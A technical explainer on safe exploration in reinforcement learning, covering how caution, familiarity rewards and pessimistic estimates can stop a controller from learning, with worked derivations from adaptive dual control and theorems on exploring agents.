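# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: when a preference for familiar states stops learning

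## Why a learning controller must explore and why it is kept near familiar states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that score. In some settings, its errors can break the controller or hurt someone nearby. Safe exploration is the study of how a controller can avoid harmful or irreversible situations during learning as well as after it. A common approach is to give the controller some preference for situations that resemble its past ones. If the preference is too strong, the controller stops gathering new data and stops improving.

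### The learning loop

A wheeled robot in an office building, for example, must find a charger before its battery runs out. The floor is divided into square cells, and at one spot the corridor opens onto a staircase going down. The robot's *state* is the cell it stands in (a real robot's state would also include speed, heading and battery level). Its *actions* are moves to the four neighbouring cells. The *reward* is the score it gets after each move, with minus 1 for the move itself and plus 50 for reaching a charger. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state.

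The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the loop that joins these parts. At each time step, the controller observes the state, chooses an action using its policy, and receives a reward and a new state. Its goal is to maximize the *return*, the sum of all later rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of distant ones. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 50 ten steps later counts for 17.4 now. The controller estimates the return of each action in each state from many passes through the loop and shifts its policy towards the actions with higher estimates.

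Suppose the robot has found a charger forty moves from its base. Without discounting, that trip returns 50 − 40 = 10. A second charger is eight moves away, past the staircase, in a room the robot has never entered. That trip would return 42, but the robot learns nothing about the room by repeating the forty-move trip. Using the best action found so far is *exploitation*, and trying actions of uncertain value is *exploration*. A robot that only exploits will keep making the forty-move trip and never find the closer charger.

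### Random trying, in a simulator and beside a staircase

The simplest way to explore is called epsilon-greedy. On most moves the robot takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. Beside the stairs, one random move in four goes over the edge. If ε is 0.1, each move there has a 2.5% chance of causing a fall, even if going over the edge never has the highest estimate. Over a hundred such moves, the chance of at least one fall is 92%.

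In a simulator a fall hardly matters, because the program resets the robot and the fall becomes one more data point. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, drew the same contrast between Atari video games, where a bad action loses some score, and the physical world, where it may destroy the machine or trap it in a state it can't leave. They added that cleverer exploration could do more harm than random moves. A robot that moves at random rarely travels far in one direction, but one that heads steadily for unvisited territory would drive down the stairs.

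In 2016, engineers mostly prevented dangerous exploration by hard-coding safeguards. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter programmed to override its learned policy with a fixed climbing manoeuvre whenever it comes too near the ground. This works if the designers can list everything that might go wrong, which they probably cannot do for a controller running a power grid. The paper therefore sketched more general approaches, several of which keep the learner close to something already trusted. The learner might start from human demonstrations and deviate from them only by a limited amount. It might also explore freely within a region where even the worst action is recoverable, or take only actions that leave it in a state from which a trusted policy could recover.

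A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented a small test of the problem. A robot on an island must reach a goal cell, and it breaks if it enters the water. At every step it receives its distance to the nearest water cell. The researchers trained two standard learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but ordinary exploration took each of them into the water more than 100 times on the way, and every entry would have wrecked a physical robot. Neither algorithm was designed to use the distance signal, so the result is weak evidence about how a purpose-built method would perform.

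### What "safe" has meant

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had already sorted earlier work into two families. One family changes what the controller maximises. In an example they take from Heger, one policy earns 311 on average but 44 at worst, while another earns 310 every time, leaving aside a later reward common to both. A controller that maximises the average picks the first policy, and one that maximises the worst case picks the second, which earns one point less on average. The other family keeps the goal but changes how the controller explores, because most exploration methods, García and Fernández write, "are blind to the risk of actions".

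Leike and colleagues listed three ways to state the safety requirement itself:

- *Ability to return.* The robot must be able to get back to its start, or to some other safe state, with high probability. This rules out the stairs. It also rules out a harmless room whose door locks behind the robot.
- *Minimum reward.* The robot must never score below some floor, so a fall counts as unsafe if its cost goes through that floor.
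- *Side constraint.* Some measured quantity, such as the distance to the stairs, must stay above zero throughout, including during learning. The island test uses this version.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) distinguishes constraints of this last kind, which must hold at every step, from costs that add up over time. A budget for such costs may allow one tumble in a thousand trips, but a single tumble violates a stepwise constraint.

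Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, set the stricter requirement that every policy used during training be safe, not just the final one. They call a set of state-action pairs a *feasible zone* if all its states satisfy the constraint and every action in it leads to a state for which the zone also contains an action. A robot that stays inside such a zone can keep operating safely forever. They note that safety during training is unnecessary with a good enough simulator, because the learner can fall in simulation instead. It becomes necessary when the simulator is poor and the learner has to train on the real robot.

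A robot that never leaves its base can satisfy all of these definitions. It can return to its start, keeps its distance from the stairs, and meets any performance minimum low enough to allow for waiting. Yang and colleagues observe that a very small feasible zone is safe but practically meaningless, because no task fits inside it. They add that the controller can collect data only from within the zone, and it needs data to show that the zone could be larger.

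### Measures of familiarity

Keeping a learner near familiar states requires a way to measure how familiar each state is. For example, the robot might have logged 1,000 visits to cells, including 400 to the corridor cell outside its base and one to the landing at the top of the stairs.

A *density model* estimates how probable each state is, given past visits. Here it gives 0.4 for the corridor cell and 0.001 for the landing. *Surprise* is the negative logarithm of that probability. With base 2 logarithms, the surprise is 1.3 bits for the corridor cell and 10.0 bits for the landing.

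*State entropy* measures how widely an agent's visits are spread across states. A robot that divides its time evenly among eight rooms has a state entropy of 3 bits, and one that never leaves a single room has zero. *Policy entropy* applies the same calculation to the choice of action. Four equally likely moves give 2 bits, while a policy that goes forward 97% of the time and in each of the other three directions 1% of the time gives 0.24. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, converts policy entropy into an effective number of actions by raising 2 to the power of the entropy, which gives 4 for the first policy and about 1.2 for the second. Either entropy can be high while the other is low. A robot that moves at random in a locked cupboard has high policy entropy and low state entropy, and one that follows a fixed patrol of the whole building has the reverse.

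The *KL penalty* lowers the learner's reward when its policy departs from a reference policy. Suppose the reference policy turns left or right at a junction with equal probability, and the learning policy now turns left 90% of the time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is 0.53 bits, so a penalty of two points per bit takes 1.06 points from the robot's reward. The strength of the restraint depends on the penalty's weight, β. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the reference policy's probability for each course of action by exp(reward/β), then rescales. With β at 1, a one-point advantage multiplies the reference odds by 2.7. With β at 0.001, the factor is e to the power 1,000, and the reference hardly restrains the learner. An action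 to which the reference gives zero probability stays at zero in both cases.

Designers build these numbers into a controller in three ways.

Suppose familiarity is a *reward*, and the robot earns ten times the density of its current cell at each step. Sitting outside its base then earns it 4 points a step, or 3 after the deduction for a move. Over a hundred steps that makes 300 points, far more than the 42 from the nearer charger. This is a small version of the dark room problem, the objection that an agent which only minimises surprise should settle in an empty, unchanging place.

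A *penalty* subtracts points for unfamiliarity, so at one point per bit of surprise, the robot loses 10 points for the landing. The better charger beyond it would add several times that many, but the robot has no estimate for a charger it has never found, so it counts only the penalty. Adaptive control has a related failure, the turn-off phenomenon, in which uncertainty makes a cautious controller shrink its actions until it stops learning.

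A threshold used as a *hard constraint* rules out unfamiliar states altogether. If the robot may not enter cells with a density below 0.01, it cannot cross the landing, however large the reward, and since only visits raise the density, the landing stays closed. The solution is to use data from inside the permitted region to infer something about what lies outside it.

### Familiar and safe are different properties

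The argument for using familiarity as a stand-in for safety depends on uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, tends to be higher where data are thin. A controller's predictions may be wrong there, and a wrong prediction near a staircase is dangerous. Each step in this argument is only a tendency, so a familiar state can still be unsafe and an unfamiliar one can be safe.

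The water around the island is familiar but dangerous. After more than 100 entries, a density model fitted to those training runs would give water cells a substantial probability, and a reward for familiar states would encourage the robot to go back in. The room with the second charger is the opposite case, unfamiliar but safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its wording between known failures, which its learned model of the world predicts with confidence, and unfamiliar situations that are "potentially unsafe", but its filter penalises both.

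One remedy is to estimate risk and uncertainty separately. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a safety critic for a robot arm that outputs the risk of a future violation and the epistemic uncertainty, each with its own threshold. A recovery policy takes over if either value exceeds its threshold. Engineers can then see why the system intervened, which they could not learn from a single density score. Separate estimates alone do not let the controller try the second charger, because high uncertainty still triggers the override even when the estimated risk is low.

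### Convergence and collapse

A robot that has stopped exploring may have finished learning, or it may have settled on a poor route too early. Its policy entropy is close to zero whether it always drives the eight-move route to the nearer charger or always drives the forty-move route, which earns 32 fewer points a trip. Settling on the longer route is an example of *exploration collapse*, in which behaviour narrows while better behaviour is still undiscovered. Jia and colleagues make a similar point about language models, where a low-entropy policy "can be confidently correct", and they treat entropy as a diagnostic rather than an explanation of why training stalls.

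Collapse can reinforce itself. Training makes successful actions more likely, so the policy tries fewer alternatives, and the next round of data gives those alternatives fewer chances to succeed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent's policy entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps and attributes the drop to this loop. Healthy convergence could also produce that drop, so diagnosing collapse requires other signs. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) lists signs for language-model training, and the table below draws on that list. The clip ratio in the table is the share of updates that hit the algorithm's limit on how far a probability may move at once.

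| What to watch | Healthy convergence | Exploration collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | Falls gradually, settles at a small positive value | Drops quickly towards zero |
| Reward | Rises, then holds at a high level | Stalls |
| Clip ratio | Steady late in training | Stays high with no useful change in the policy |
| Output | Test performance holds | Repetition jumps, test performance starts to fall |

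These signs don't show whether the agent could do better than its plateau, since nobody has the undiscovered route to compare it with. A more direct test is to restore exploration and see whether learning resumes. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Long-MDR* with an agent that answers questions through long series of web searches. They diagnosed collapse only when entropy fell sharply while reward stayed flat over several consecutive checks. They then resumed training from an earlier checkpoint with a stronger entropy bonus, and reward began to rise again, so the first plateau was not the limit of what the agent could learn. It is less clear which change caused the improvement, because they lowered the learning rate at the same time.

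### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof can establish that a given penalty or constraint must stop learning, or that a safe region must grow, for every system that meets its assumptions, but a real building may not meet them. Yang and colleagues, for instance, assume a model whose error bounds always contain the truth. They argue that a safe region can expand only if the environment is continuous enough for data inside the region to constrain what happens outside it.

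Simulations let researchers count every fall, rerun the same training with one part removed, and examine states the controller never reached. They are good for demonstrating failures, but Leike and colleagues warn that a test suite cannot prove that a problem is absent. Experiments on physical machines include the sensor noise, friction and repair bills that simulators leave out, but they involve few trials and usually only one task.

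The largest experiments on KL penalties and falling policy entropy are training runs of language models. Most of these runs involve no hazard like a staircase, so they are evidence about whether learning stops, but much weaker evidence about whether caution prevented harm. Averaging can also hide how much runs differ. Jia and colleagues found that the familiar pattern of accuracy levelling off as entropy drops looks much more regular in averaged curves than in single runs. Gridworld averages can mislead too, since Leike and colleagues discarded the worst-performing quarter of their runs before averaging because A2C's entropy occasionally collapsed.

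## Derivations of how caution and familiarity stop learning

Long before reinforcement learning took shape in the late 1980s, engineers working on adaptive control knew that a cautious controller can stop learning. Adaptive control deals with machines whose physical properties the controller has to estimate while running them. Its equations are short enough to solve by hand, and they show how caution can keep the controller from collecting the data that would have made caution unnecessary. A reward for familiar states can stop learning in a similar way, even without any concern for danger, and so can one unlucky estimate that the controller never rechecks.

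### Acting and probing

In 1960 the Soviet control theorist A. A. Feldbaum argued that the controller of a partly unknown system must both steer the system towards its target and probe it, disturbing it enough to find out how it responds. He called this *dual control*. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, call the right mix of steering and probing "the grand goal" of adaptive control, and they link the two tasks to exploration and exploitation in machine learning.

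Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, work through what is perhaps the simplest case. Let x be a robot's distance from its target and u the push from its motors. One step later the distance is

x′ = ax + bu + noise.

The robot knows a, but it doesn't know b, the *gain*, which sets how strongly a push moves it. Its belief about b is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The noise averages zero and has variance Q. Each step costs x′² for being off target plus Uu² for effort. Averaged over the noise and the possible values of b, a push of u costs

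(ax + mu)² + vu² + Q + Uu².

The term vu² is the charge for not knowing b, and the robot can avoid it entirely by not pushing. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the *cautious* control law:

u = −amx / (U + v + m²).

The push gets smaller as the variance v grows. A robot that treated its best estimate of b as the truth would leave out v and use u = −amx / (U + m²). Control engineers call this *certainty equivalence*.

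After the push, the robot subtracts the known quantity ax from x′. What remains is bu plus noise, which is a measurement of b. Bayes' rule then gives the new variance:

v′ = vQ / (u²v + Q), or equivalently 1/v′ = 1/v + u²/Q.

So the information gained in a step grows with the square of the push, and a robot that doesn't push learns nothing about b.

### The turn-off phenomenon in numbers

When a, m, x, U and Q are all 1 and the variance starts at 1, the cautious robot pushes with u = −1/3 and the variance falls to 0.9. If the variance starts at 100, it pushes with u = −1/102 and the variance falls only to about 99. The robot that ignores its uncertainty pushes with u = −0.5 in both cases, which reduces a variance of 100 to about 3.8 in one step.

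Caution is still the right choice if only the next step counts. The table shows the effect of multiplying the v in the cautious law by different weights at a variance of 100. Ritschel's lecture course *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025) uses a similar parameter to move between the types of controller.

| Weight on uncertainty | Push | Expected cost of this step | Variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
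| 1 (cautious) | −0.0098 | 1.99 | 99.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.045 | 2.12 | 82.9 |
| 0 (certainty equivalence) | −0.5 | 26.5 | 3.8 |
| −0.01 (a small bonus for learning) | −1 | 102 | 0.99 |

Doing nothing would give a loss of 2.00, so the cautious robot reduces its loss by about 0.01 by acting. Certainty equivalence gives a loss 13 times as large on this step, but the robot then knows b far better on the next one.

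This is the turn-off phenomenon, the subject of Wittenmark's 1971 report *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. In the limit that Klenske and Hennig describe, as the variance grows, the push tends to zero, the variance after the push approaches the variance before it, and the system "will never learn or act", even far from its target.

If x and m stay at 1, the cautious robot still learns at any finite variance, but slowly. Each step reduces the variance v by v²/((v + 1)(v + 4)), which is always less than 1. The robot needs about 125 steps to reduce the variance from 100 to 1, while the certainty-equivalent robot, which ignores uncertainty, needs four. Both robots stop learning completely if m is zero, because then the push is zero and neither the mean nor the variance changes.

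The outcome also depends on whether the gain b is constant. Suppose wear or a changing load makes b drift, adding 2 to the variance at every step. The cautious robot removes less than 1 per step, so its uncertainty grows without limit and its push shrinks toward zero. Certainty equivalence keeps the variance below 6 under the same drift. Ritschel accordingly recommends cautious control for systems with constant or nearly constant parameters and calls it unsuitable for general time-varying systems.

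### Why looking two steps ahead restores probing

The cautious law minimises the cost of one step. Klenske and Hennig point out that this makes it the correct law for the final step of any plan, after which new information has no use. With two steps to go, what the robot learns from the first push can improve the second.

A small example with no noise shows the difference. A robot is 10 units from its target, and its prior gives equal probability to b = +1 and b = −1, as if the motor might be wired backwards. Both a and U are 1. The mean of b is zero, so the cautious law gives no push. The robot stays at 10 and incurs a loss of 100 per step, or 200 over two steps.

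Now suppose it pushes with u = 1. It lands at 11 or at 9, for an average cost of 102 including effort, so this is the worse choice for a single step. But the landing point shows the sign of b, so it can halve its distance on the second step. That step has an average cost of 50.5, which makes the total 152.5 instead of 200. Pushing with u = −1 works equally well. Klenske and Hennig computed the two-step cost of their own system by random sampling and also found the lowest average cost on either side of zero push, not at zero.

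Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, identify exactly where this incentive to explore comes from in a model with one unknown. They split the future cost into a part that includes the effect of today's action on later uncertainty and a part that does not. The whole incentive comes from the first part, which a one-step controller never computes.

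A controller that plans ahead may still do nothing for a while. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives an explicit dual controller for a system with one input, a known A (the matrix version of a) and an unknown B (the matrix version of b). The controller guards against the worst case instead of minimising an average. In a simulation of an unstable system, it does nothing for three steps because exploration isn't worthwhile in that region, then randomises its input for one step and quickly learns B. Inaction alone is therefore weak evidence of turn-off.

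### Why nobody computes the exact answer

In the two-step problem, the best second push depends on the updated mean and variance, which both depend on the first push and on what the robot observed after it. Klenske and Hennig write out the best second push for their one-dimensional system as a ratio of fourth-order polynomials in the unknown gain. The cost contains the square of this ratio, and the average cost has no closed form. The degree of the polynomials rises with each further planning step.

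The alternative is to treat the robot's belief as part of its state and tabulate the best action for every possible belief. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, did this for a static system with one unknown number. Their grid had 121 means, 81 variances and 401 candidate inputs at each point, so one sweep took about 3.9 million evaluations. Where the mean was small and the variance large, the computed policy used larger inputs than it would have based on the current estimate alone. The cautious law uses its smallest inputs in that same region. They also proved that the computation converges for a model that replaces the usual bell-shaped noise with a simpler kind, but it is not known how close that model's solution is to the original's.

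A table like this is manageable because the belief consists of two numbers. With ten unknown parameters, the belief would consist of 65 numbers (ten means, ten variances and 45 covariances), and a grid with a hundred values for each would contain 10^130 points.

Practical controllers therefore use approximations. Wittenmark writes in *Adaptive dual control* (2002) that many of these start from a cautious controller and add active probing, for example through a term in the cost that reflects the quality of the parameter estimates. Ritschel lists others, such as a minimum input size, a cap on the variance, or an added test signal. He notes that a minimum input does not prevent turn-off but adds a disturbance when turn-off happens. A more elaborate method from 1973, which Klenske and Hennig revived, plans a path as if the estimates were correct and approximates how future observations would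 change the cost around that path. It then searches numerically for the best current action.

### Ignoring uncertainty is not a general cure

Certainty equivalence learns by accident. It appears to be the better learner in the comparison at a variance of 100 because its pushes happen to be large, but in some systems large pushes are uninformative.

Suppose a and b are unknown and the robot always pushes with u = −0.5x. Its next distance is then (a − 0.5b)x plus noise. This is 0.5x plus noise both when a = 1 and b = 1 and when a = 1.5 and b = 2, so the robot can't distinguish these two systems however much data it collects under this rule. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) describes this problem as the reason researchers add deliberate exploration, but it also identifies systems in which certainty equivalence does well without fully identifying the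 dynamics. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) studies systems in which the action affects what the controller can measure. In some of these systems certainty equivalence benefits greatly from feedback, while in others only active probing does, and its advantage grows linearly.

Turn-off requires an unknown that only action can reveal, so some systems need no probing. If the unknown is a constant slope in the floor that adds d to the robot's position at every step, the robot learns d equally fast whether it pushes or not. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) traces the general rule to Bar-Shalom and Tse, who held that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal exactly when the control cannot influence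 the size of later estimation errors. Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in half of the proof and gave a counterexample in which certainty equivalence is optimal even though the control does influence those errors.

### Turn-off in simulated helicopters and wheeled robots

Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis (1985), in *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon*, tested a multi-input version of the problem. Their simplified linear model related a helicopter's vibration to the rapid control inputs meant to cancel it, with constant but unknown parameters. The cautious controller turned off "in many instances". Their dual controller corrected the cautious law using the sensitivity of expected future cost to uncertainty. It avoided turn-off and bursts, and in repeated random simulations it did better than both the cautious controller and certainty equivalence. Bursts may occur because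 the cautious law makes the push proportional to x, so an idle controller that lets the error grow will eventually push hard with a poor estimate of the gain.

The following year, Mookerjee, Molusis and Bar-Shalom (1986) simulated nonlinear and slowly changing models as well as constant ones in *An investigation of adaptive controllers for helicopter vibration*. Caution sometimes led to unacceptable vibration control. The 1985 result is more informative, because caution should work best when parameters are constant.

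In *A Novel Dual Adaptive Neuro-Controller Based on the Unscented Transform*, Bugeja and Fabri (2009) got a milder result with a simulated wheeled robot, which had to follow a moving reference path while a small neural network learned its dynamics from scratch. They tested two learning methods, the extended Kalman filter and the more accurate unscented Kalman filter. For each method, they ran 100 one-minute trials with varying loads and friction and added up the tracking error in each trial.

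| Controller | Mean cost, unscented filter | Mean cost, extended filter |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 140 | 192 |
| Cautious | 48 | 67 |
| Dual | 47 | 61 |

A controller that knew the robot's exact parameters scored 39. Caution alone achieved nearly all of the possible improvement. Ignoring uncertainty was the serious mistake, with motor torques reaching 140 newton-metres in one trial. The dual controller's advantage was clearer in its consistency under the extended filter, where the variance of the cost fell from 3,847 to 731.

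The experiment provides limited evidence about turn-off for two reasons. Bugeja and Fabri's dual controller is a cautious controller with the weight on uncertainty cut to a fifth, like the second row of the table for a variance of 100, and it doesn't plan two steps ahead. The robot also had to follow a moving path, which, unlike holding a position, probably kept its inputs large enough to learn from, however cautious the controller was.

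### A reward that makes leaving home more expensive every day

Turn-off happens only when the controller doesn't know the gain. But if a designer rewards the controller for staying in familiar states, it can stop exploring even when it knows exactly how everything works. The example below is a worked illustration, not an experiment.

Take a floor of ten cells on which the robot can move or stay where it is. It keeps a log of the cell it occupied at each of its n past steps, and its density model is

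p = (count + 1) / (n + 10),

where the count is the number of log entries for the cell in question. Adding 1 to each count gives unseen cells a small probability instead of zero. At each step the robot receives ln p for the cell it enters or stays in, using the log as it stood before that step. This is minus the surprise, in natural logarithms, so the highest possible reward is just under zero.

Suppose the robot has spent all n steps so far at home. Before the k-th step from now, the log will hold n + k − 1 entries wherever the robot has been. No cell's count can exceed that number, so the reward on that step can be at most ln((n + k)/(n + k + 9)). A robot that stays at home receives this maximum every time, so staying put is optimal over any number of steps, with or without discounting. The argument also works if home is merely the most-visited cell, because no other cell can overtake it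 while the robot stays there.

Now put a task reward three moves away. The robot would cross two cells it has never entered and reach a third, also new, where the episode ends. The three new cells pay

ln(1/(n + 10)) + ln(1/(n + 11)) + ln(1/(n + 12)),

and three steps at home pay

ln((n + 1)/(n + 10)) + ln((n + 2)/(n + 11)) + ln((n + 3)/(n + 12)).

The denominators cancel in the difference, which is ln((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)). This is about 13.6 after 90 steps at home and about 20.7 after 990. The task reward has to exceed this difference before the trip beats three more steps at home. Every tenfold increase in time at home adds about 7 points to the reward needed, so a reward of 15 is enough to make the robot leave after 90 steps but not after 990, although the floor and the goal are the same.

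The logarithm causes this growth. If the robot's reward were the density itself, the gap would be 2.7 after 90 steps and 2.97 after 990, and could never exceed 3. The logarithm has no lower bound, so the reward for entering a cell keeps falling as the cell becomes less probable under the model.

The proof makes two assumptions about the world, and one matters more than the other. Without a "stay" action, the robot could move back and forth between two cells. If each cell had 45 of the 90 log entries, three more steps of this would beat visiting three new cells by 11.5 points instead of 13.6, and the robot would still never reach the goal.

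The assumption that the world is static matters much more. Suppose that in nine of the cells passers-by keep shoving the robot at random from one to another, and that the tenth, which it has never entered, is quiet. With ten visits to each busy cell, the robot gets a reward of about −2.2 per step there. Its first step in the quiet cell gives −4.6, but the reward rises with each further step as the cell becomes more familiar. If the robot can stay there undisturbed, after roughly 30 steps its total reward is higher than if it had remained in the busy cells. The same reward therefore gives a robot that can predict this a reason to go somewhere new. SMiRL, an algorithm that rewards familiar states, was designed for such unstable surroundings.

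Another condition is that the competing plans last equally long. Every step at home carries a small penalty, because ln p is always below zero, and ending the episode stops these penalties. After 90 steps at home, the trip through three new cells carries a total penalty of 13.8. Staying home for more than about 350 further steps carries a larger one, so a robot with a longer horizon would leave even for a goal with no reward, just to end the episode, which is not what the designer wanted. After 990 steps at home, the break-even point rises to about 9,000 further steps.

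### An estimate that no visit corrects

The robot at home has correct beliefs and stays there because of its reward. A controller with an ordinary task reward can also get stuck, when acting on a wrong belief keeps it from collecting the data that would correct that belief.

Suppose the robot has two routes. The old one always scores 5. The new one scores 6 with 60% probability and 4 otherwise, so it averages 5.2 and is the better route. The robot takes the new route as long as its average score there so far is at least 5, and otherwise goes back to the old one.

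The robot's first trip on the new route scores 4 with a probability of 40%, and then it never returns. If the trip scores 6, the robot continues, but it quits as soon as the 4s outnumber the 6s. The chance that this ever happens is 0.4/0.6, so in two runs out of three the robot abandons the better route for good, estimating its value at below 5 when it is 5.2. If we swap the probabilities, the new route averages 4.8. An early lucky run may make the robot overrate it, but more trips bring the average down, and the robot is certain to quit eventually. Further trips correct an overestimate, but the robot doesn't make the trips that would correct an underestimate.

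Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They proposed that the habit of repeating successful actions can make people and organisations reluctant to take risks or to change, a reluctance that observers often attribute to temperament or culture. Denrell later extended the theory, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, to learners that choose a disappointing option less often but don't drop it. Epsilon-greedy exploration fits that description, so occasional random trips along the new route would weaken the effect but might not remove it at once.

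Even an optimal planner can get stuck, though it would give the new route more chances than the robot's crude rule does. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a shop that doesn't know how demand depends on price and chooses repeatedly from a finite set of prices. The shop plans ahead perfectly and discounts future profit, but in general it may never learn the true demand. Later economists extended this result, known as *incomplete learning*, to wider ranges of possible prices.

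Suppose the robot choosing between the two routes knows that the new one is either good (averaging 5.2) or bad (averaging 4.8), with equal odds at the start. Each score of 4 multiplies the odds of "good" by 2/3, and each 6 multiplies them by 3/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, even if one more trip could reveal for certain whether the route is good, the future benefit would be at most 1.8 points times the probability that it is. Once that probability is below 1 in 11, the expected loss on the trip is larger than this maximum benefit, and an optimal robot stops taking the new route.

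Six more 4s than 6s are enough to make the robot quit, and a good route has a (2/3)⁶, or 8.8%, chance of producing that excess at some point. The true probability is at least that high, because the calculation overstates what the robot can learn from one trip and so makes it quit too late. With a discount factor of 0.99, this lower bound falls to 0.8%. A more patient robot is therefore less likely to make the permanent mistake of abandoning a good route, but it still can, even though it has correctly judged that another test is unlikely to be worthwhile.

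Deliberate conservatism makes the problem worse because it lowers a route's estimate even without bad luck. Suppose the designer subtracts 2/√N from the average score of a route with N visits. After 400 trips with an average score of 5, the old route counts as 4.9. A new route that scored 6 on its only trip counts as 4, so the robot avoids it despite the good result. Each further trip along the old route slightly raises its estimate and leaves the new route's unchanged. A safety critic that overestimates the danger of a room can have the same effect if the robot then never enters the room and so never records a harmless visit.

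### What the mechanisms share and where they part

In all of these cases, the controller's actions determine which data it gets, and its preference keeps it from collecting the data that could change its behaviour. The cautious robot's pushes are too small to measure the gain. The robot at home logs another entry for home at every step. The robot on the old route collects more scores for a route it already knows. None of these failures requires a faulty sensor or a programming error, and the last two can occur even when there is no danger.

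They differ in what would get the robot moving again.

| | Turn-off | Log reward for familiarity | Uncorrected pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What holds the robot in place | Uncertainty about how the system responds | The reward itself | A low estimate of the alternative |
| Effect of telling it the truth | It acts | None, unless the task pays enough | It switches |
| Effect of planning further ahead | Restores probing when information is worth its cost | None in a static world with plans of equal length | Makes permanent errors rarer |
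| Effect of more time in place | Slow recovery if the gain is constant, none if it drifts fast | The price of leaving rises | The low estimate stays as it was |

Planning further ahead helps only if the controller is allowed to take the informative action. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, examines controllers that must remain safe under every model they have not yet ruled out. In his example, a device earns reward in proportion to the command u. If the device is worn, each command also uses up an amount of its limited heat margin proportional to u², while a healthy device doesn't heat up at all. The controller can tell the two apart only by running the device, and the information it gains grows with u².

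The heat margin of a worn device therefore limits how much evidence the controller can collect before it has to risk treating the device as healthy. With a margin of 8 and wear and noise both set to 1, the limit is 4 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), however long the controller waits. The controller needs more evidence for longer tasks, because Saligrama permits less risk in them, and for 1,000 steps it needs about 13.8 nats. Every controller that meets the safety requirement then performs worse than one given the information that the device is healthy, by an amount proportional to the length of the task.

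Saligrama also proves that the controller can recover if it can repeat a safe experiment that keeps giving information and returns the system to a common starting condition. In his braking example, braking as hard as possible is both safe and informative, so the controller learns what it needs without taking a risk.

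## Theorems on the danger of exploring and the limits of copying a trusted policy

Saligrama's controller can recover because it can repeat a safe experiment, but some systems allow no such experiment. Suppose a robot faces two unmarked doors. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and neither opens from the far side. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. No algorithm can guarantee a good outcome, because the robot can learn what is behind a door only by going through it.

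A weaker guarantee, that the robot will eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, is also dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that explores enough to offer this guarantee in every environment of a broad class ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

### Eventual optimality requires trying everything

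The agent in the theorem has a single run with no resets and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. Its environment can be any in which a computer could calculate the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the whole history so far, so it may change over time or contain traps.

The *value* V of a policy at some moment is its expected discounted future reward, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1. V* is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same moment. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class, V* − V tends to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time tends to zero. Both definitions measure value from the agent's current situation, so a robot lying wrecked at the bottom of the stairs counts as optimal because no policy could do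 better from there.

The theorem's one assumption about the real environment, called *No Heaven*, is that no course of action has a value that approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal reward forever. The theorem doesn't assume that traps exist, but deals with them through the definition of an event that is *accessible infinitely often*. An event meets this definition if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of k steps would cause the event with probability above some ε > 0.

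The theorem states that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or stops being accessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, either the agent is destroyed or, after some time, it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it became unable to harm itself.

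The proof is easiest to follow using the example of a robot that keeps returning to the landing at the top of the stairs and the plan "drive down the stairs".

1. Suppose the robot carries out this plan only finitely often, say four times.
2. Construct a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the fifth descent, after which every reward is 1 forever. A computer can calculate its probabilities too, so it belongs to the class.
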